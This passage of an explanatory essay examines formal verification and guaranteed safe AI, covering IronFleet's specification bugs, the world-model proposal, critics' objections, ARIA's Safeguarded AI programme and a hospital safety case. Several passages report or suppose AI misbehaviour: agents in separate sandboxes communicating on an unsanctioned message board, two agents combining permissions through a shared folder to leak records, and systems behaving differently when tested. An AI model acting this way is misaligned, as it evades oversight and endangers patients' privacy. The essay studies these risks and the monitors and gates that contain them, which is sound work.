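One of the specification bugs shows how hard it can be to specify what people meant. If a client resends a request that seems to have been lost, IronFleet recognises the duplicate and carries out the request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. The developers replied that they already knew this and didn't consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission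 as a bug, because applications generally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once.

The study is also good evidence that the proofs worked. It took more than eight months, and the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature distributed systems without proofs, but found none. They also found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

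Most of the faulty components are only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One automatically disables parts of a program and reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be missing a requirement. The numbers come from only three prototypes, though. Fonseca and colleagues also left out bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so their results don't show how common those are.

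### Unguarded routes and later changes

The bugs in these systems were accidents, but an AI agent working on a difficult task may also search for routes its designers overlooked. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

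Separate proofs about each agent may not be enough once the agents can communicate. Suppose one hospital agent can read records but has no internet access, while another has internet access but can't read records. Neither can leak a record alone. If they share a folder, the first can leave a record there and the second can upload it, without either exceeding its permissions.

A guarantee can also stop holding when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. Other drivers then get used to such vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them, so the test result may no longer apply. A proof that assumed the old driving style would have the same problem.

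### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI needs stronger evidence than tests can provide. They propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

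The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate with enough computation. The world model should include every future effect that matters for the specification and, where possible, overestimate what could happen.

Without a world model, developers can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. The hospital could prove, for example, that its agent sends records only to approved addresses. To prove that no unauthorised person ever reads a record, it would also have to model what happens at the clinic, including who can open the files there.

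Dalrymple and colleagues assume that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants, and should meet standards at least as strict. That requirement is reasonable for systems that could do comparable damage, and they apply it only above some threshold of risk or capability.

Their next premise is that testing alone can't meet such standards. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They write that a vehicle with a million safe miles probably fails less than once per million miles. But a million safe miles supports that rate with only about 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take about three million, so the statistics support their premise even more strongly than their example suggests.

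They conclude that a model-based approach will be necessary. But even if tests are inadequate, a good enough world model may also be out of reach, so the conclusion assumes that people can build one. Much of the evidence for a world model also comes from observation, which brings back some of the uncertainty of testing. The advantage of a world model is that it can allow for behaviour nobody has observed yet.

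### Does a guarantee need an exact model of the world?

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered bugs in the software, not the landing itself.

A proof concerns a formal model, and no formal model of the physical world is exact. But this objection also depends on a false premise, that a guarantee about the world needs an exact model. The care robot in the corridor is a counterexample. Its formal model allows for the person either stepping towards the robot or not, without predicting which will happen, so the guarantee holds as long as the person never moves more than one cell per turn.

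Engineers can make this model more cautious, but then the robot can do less. If the person can move up to $k$ cells per turn, the shield lets the robot drive at speed 3 only when it has at least

$$6 + 2k$$

free cells in front of it. That is 8 cells for $k = 1$ and 16 for $k = 5$. If the model lets the person cover any distance in one turn, the robot can never go faster than speed 1. A more cautious model is more likely to cover what really happens, but beyond some point the robot is too slow to be useful.

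The critics are therefore right about systems whose surroundings nobody can describe in a way that is both safe and useful. Almost any sentence from a chatbot could mislead some reader, so a model of readers that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out nearly everything the chatbot could say. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI concede that it is a poor fit for chatbots, but they expect it to work in narrower, well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains.

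Proving safety in biology is more controversial. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove each sequence is safe for humans. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro rejects this reading and says they meant a machine that makes only sequences from an approved list. Other critics argue that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating it in a whole human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell.

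Other supporters do want to analyse the sequences, and they reply that this doesn't require predicting the course of the disease. A virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which enter cells on purpose, but that is acceptable for a cautious check.

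The reply shows that a proof of safety may need much less than a simulated body, but it depends on two further premises. The first is that the comparison never misses a dangerous pair, and supporters admit that the full scheme is beyond current abilities. The second is that a sequence can do harm only by entering human cells, which is false because it could also encode a toxin or a virus that destroys crops. The proof would therefore support the claim that a particular virus can't infect human cells, but not the claim that a sequence is safe.

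With the approved list that Omohundro describes, engineers don't have to prove anything about biology. A biosafety board, for example, could decide which sequences are on the list, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. Similarly, the hospital's gate can look up consent but doesn't work out whether sharing a record is good for the patient. The proof about the machine is feasible because the board decides which sequences are safe. The proof also has to assume that nobody can tamper with the machine.

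Critics also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world. AI can now do most of the proving, as the proofs for 123 software libraries and for Signal's code confirm. But the formal models that leading language models write often don't match the real software, even though software is far simpler than a human body.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the safety problem rather than solving it. Developers have to show that the world model is accurate enough and the verification is sound, instead of showing that the AI system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

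The proof replaces one question with others, but the argument holds only if the new questions are no easier, which varies from case to case. For the hospital, the original question is whether a language model with a trillion parameters will ever send a record without consent. The new questions include whether clerks enter letters within a day and whether every transfer goes through the gate. People can investigate both with ordinary methods, so the new problem is much easier. For a chatbot that must not deceive anyone, the new question is how every possible reader will react, which is no easier than the original.

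Building a world model, like threat modelling, requires people to list what could go wrong, so threat modelling isn't necessarily preferable even where the new questions are hard. The two methods compete for time but can share much of their work. Hatfield-Dodds also wants formal verification as one part of a portfolio.

The same talk calls the weights of large networks completely intractable for formal verification. Supporters largely agree and propose verifying what a system is about to do instead of proving properties of its weights.

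Some supporters suggest using AI only as a tool that produces verified software, not as an autonomous agent. Hatfield-Dodds objects that ordinary software can't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that a tool becomes an agent when someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer. The second objection holds for anyone who can use the tool without restrictions. A gate that accepts only verified outputs would stop this loop, but only if users can't bypass the gate, so this approach also depends on complete mediation.

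A guarantee is relative to the world model, and no proof inside the model can show that the world still fits it. This answers another criticism, that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need the monitoring that supporters also recommend. A monitor can detect a mismatch, as ModelPlex does, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been putting these ideas into practice since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

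That plan has changed considerably. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that it changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser.

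So far, the programme has mostly produced theory and preparatory work. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects meant to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs, of which 7 were finished. According to ARIA, a team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply process. The team is still working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems based on this work.

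The cybersecurity plan is more concrete. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, seeks three to six teams that use AI to build verified security software. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA includes the attackers because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may leave out a real attack, and the trusted base may contain false assumptions. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support this decision.

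The first projects were due to start in September 2026. In early December, ARIA was accepting further applications and had not yet announced the first winners. The programme ends in late 2027.

HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, gives some reason to expect success with software. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from purely technical attacks. The rest comes from attacks that use methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers, which the formal models do not cover.

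The change of plan isn't evidence that modelling physical systems failed, since ARIA gives other reasons for it. But success in cybersecurity wouldn't answer the critics' main objection, because software follows exact rules that people wrote, unlike a human body or a road full of drivers.

### Recording the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can combine a proof with tests, inspections and records. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a "positive" safety case, which gives reasons to believe the system is safe instead of reporting that testers found nothing wrong.

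The hospital's safety case might claim that its agent never starts sending a record more than a day after a withdrawal arrives, unless the patient has consented again. The proof supports this claim only together with the six assumptions, so the safety case lists evidence for each:

| Assumption | Evidence | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks enter every letter within a day | Arrival stamps compared with the register for a random sample of letters | Every month |
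| The formal model includes every way in which the agent can send a record | Tests with lost, delayed and repeated messages; a monitor that compares the agent's log with the model | Continuously |
| The formula says what the hospital means | Review by patients, doctors and lawyers; the proof fails for the original, faulty agent | When the rules change |
| Every transfer goes through the gate | A list of all accounts and network connections; an outside team's attempts to get around the gate | After every change to the network |
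| The proof checker, operating system and database work correctly | Exact versions and known bugs; a second proof checker accepts the proof | After every security warning |
| The running software is the version that engineers verified | A digital fingerprint of the program files | At every start |

The entries have to use words as the proof does. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that simulations, monitors and safety cases may interpret a system's operating limits differently. At the hospital, "a day" could mean 24 hours in the formal model and one working day in the clerks' instructions. A letter that arrives on Friday afternoon might then wait until Monday, a delay the proof wouldn't cover.

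The table also shows a regulator how much weaker some of the evidence is than the proof. If the hospital checks 300 randomly chosen letters and finds none late, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all letters are late, but it can't conclude that none are. If each of the six assumptions has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 6%, even though the proof contains no error.

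A regulator also needs a reason to believe that the proof is about the hospital's system and not some other one. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with the question of how a company can let others check a proof without revealing confidential information. A digital fingerprint shows that two sets of files are identical, but the regulator still has to trust the computer that reports the fingerprint.

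The safety case should also specify what happens when the evidence changes. If the monthly sample contains letters that clerks entered after three days, the hospital has to weaken its claim from one day to at least three, or stop the agent until the clerks meet the deadline again. It doesn't have to redo the proof about the agent.
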